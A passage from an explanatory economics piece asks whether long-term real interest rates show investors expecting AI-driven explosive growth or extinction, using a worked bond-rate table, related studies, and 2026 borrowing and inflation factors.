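Fear of extinction has a similar effect, because people have no reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore argued that real rates should rise whether investors expect AI to enrich people or to kill them. They also found that real rates across countries tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% in early 2023, so they concluded that investors expected neither outcome within the next few decades.

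This is good evidence against near-certainty, but a modest probability of faster growth affects bonds much less. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year for ten years, and then growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 15% for the next twenty. With the same ρ and θ as before, the yearly real rate on a bond that repays its buyer after 30 years depends on the chance of a jump as follows.

| Chance of a jump to 15% growth | 30-year real interest rate |
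|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.6% |

People value the bond's repayment about 11 times as much if the jump never happens, because they will be that much poorer. The bond's price therefore depends mostly on the future without the jump, unless the jump is very likely. If investors shared Erdil's doubts and gave explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance, long-term rates would be only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points higher. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or saving habits could easily hide such a rise.

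Critics have raised other objections. Investors may be wrong about AI, and the few who expect an explosion cannot borrow enough to move a market as large as government bonds. The gains might go mainly to the owners of AI companies. Workers who expected to lose their jobs would then save more, which would push rates down. New products could keep extra money valuable even to very rich people, which would lower θ.

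In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. Standard theory implies that investors lowered their expectations of consumption growth or became less worried about extreme outcomes. The result does not fit the idea that investors were steadily becoming convinced of explosive growth, although there were few releases and other news also affects yields.

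Any rise in long-term American interest rates in 2026 could also have several causes. The federal government is borrowing heavily, and the war in the Middle East has raised energy prices, which can make investors demand compensation for inflation. AI companies are also competing for the world's savings. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), the largest data-centre operators plan to increase their yearly capital spending by $500 billion from its 2026 level. Heavy borrowing by the government and companies can raise real rates even if lenders don't expect economic growth to change.

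Macroeconomists in the December survey reported by Econbrowser expected growth to continue. Their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later, and they thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending.

Comparing different bonds can help separate these explanations. Fear of inflation should raise yields on ordinary bonds more than on inflation-protected ones, and American government borrowing should affect American rates most. If investors came to expect explosive growth worldwide, inflation-protected yields should rise in many countries at once, especially on bonds that mature after investors expect that growth to begin.
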